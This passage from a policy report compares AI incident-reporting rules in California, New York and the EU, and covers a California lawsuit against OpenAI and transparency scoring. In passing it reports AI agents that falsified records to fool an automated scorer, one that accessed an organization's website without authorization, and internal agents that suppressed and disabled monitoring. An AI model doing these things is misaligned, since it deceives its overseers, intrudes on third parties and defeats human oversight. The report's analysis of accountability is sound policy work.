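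| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
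| What the public sees | An annual summary without names, from 2027 | An annual report by the office | No routine publication of individual reports |
| Must the developer name the layer of a fix? | No | No | Not as such, but it must report corrective measures |

A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model, so a developer could comply without mentioning a fix. A report under the EU's code should give more detail, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and what the company has done or intends to do in response. A regulator could often tell from a good report whether the company had retrained the model or added a filter, but the public could not, because the report is confidential.

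The legal triggers for a report are also narrow. Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack, so California's provision on deception is the most likely to apply. The agents did falsify records, and ExploitGym wasn't designed to provoke that. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and lawyers could argue about whether the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders can't use one to find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

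The Australian case fits even less well. A 72-hour deadline would have forced OpenAI to act sooner, and so would a 15-day deadline unless OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. But accessing a website without hurting anyone would probably not count as a critical safety incident. Even if it did, the report would have gone to state officials in California or New York. None of the three regimes requires a developer to tell an organization that its model broke into the organization's systems, although privacy and computer-crime laws may.

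On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing, claiming that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the Hugging Face hack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

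Bonta's complaint also alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. No court has tested these claims yet. But a lawsuit can compel a company to hand over internal records that none of the reporting laws would make public, including the reasons staff gave for letting a test continue.

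### Purchasing rules and transparency scores

The US government can also ask for information as a customer. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors show that they comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The office issued its guidance that December. A vendor can therefore comply without disclosing the system prompt. Any disclosure goes to the agency buying the model, and the order doesn't mention notice of later edits, so it doesn't create a public archive where readers can compare versions.

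The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares companies' disclosures more broadly. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while Anthropic and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

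A total out of 100 is weak evidence of whether a company explains its fixes. The original 2023 indicators included one point for a documented change log and another for a protocol on model versions. Under a yes-or-no rule, a company can earn the first point with notes like OpenAI's, which give no figures on whether a fault has become rarer. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, objected to the 2023 edition partly because it rewarded paperwork suited to commercial products and so underrated projects that had publicly released their models and data. The same objection applies to fixes, because a company could score well for describing how it reports incidents and still wait weeks to report one.
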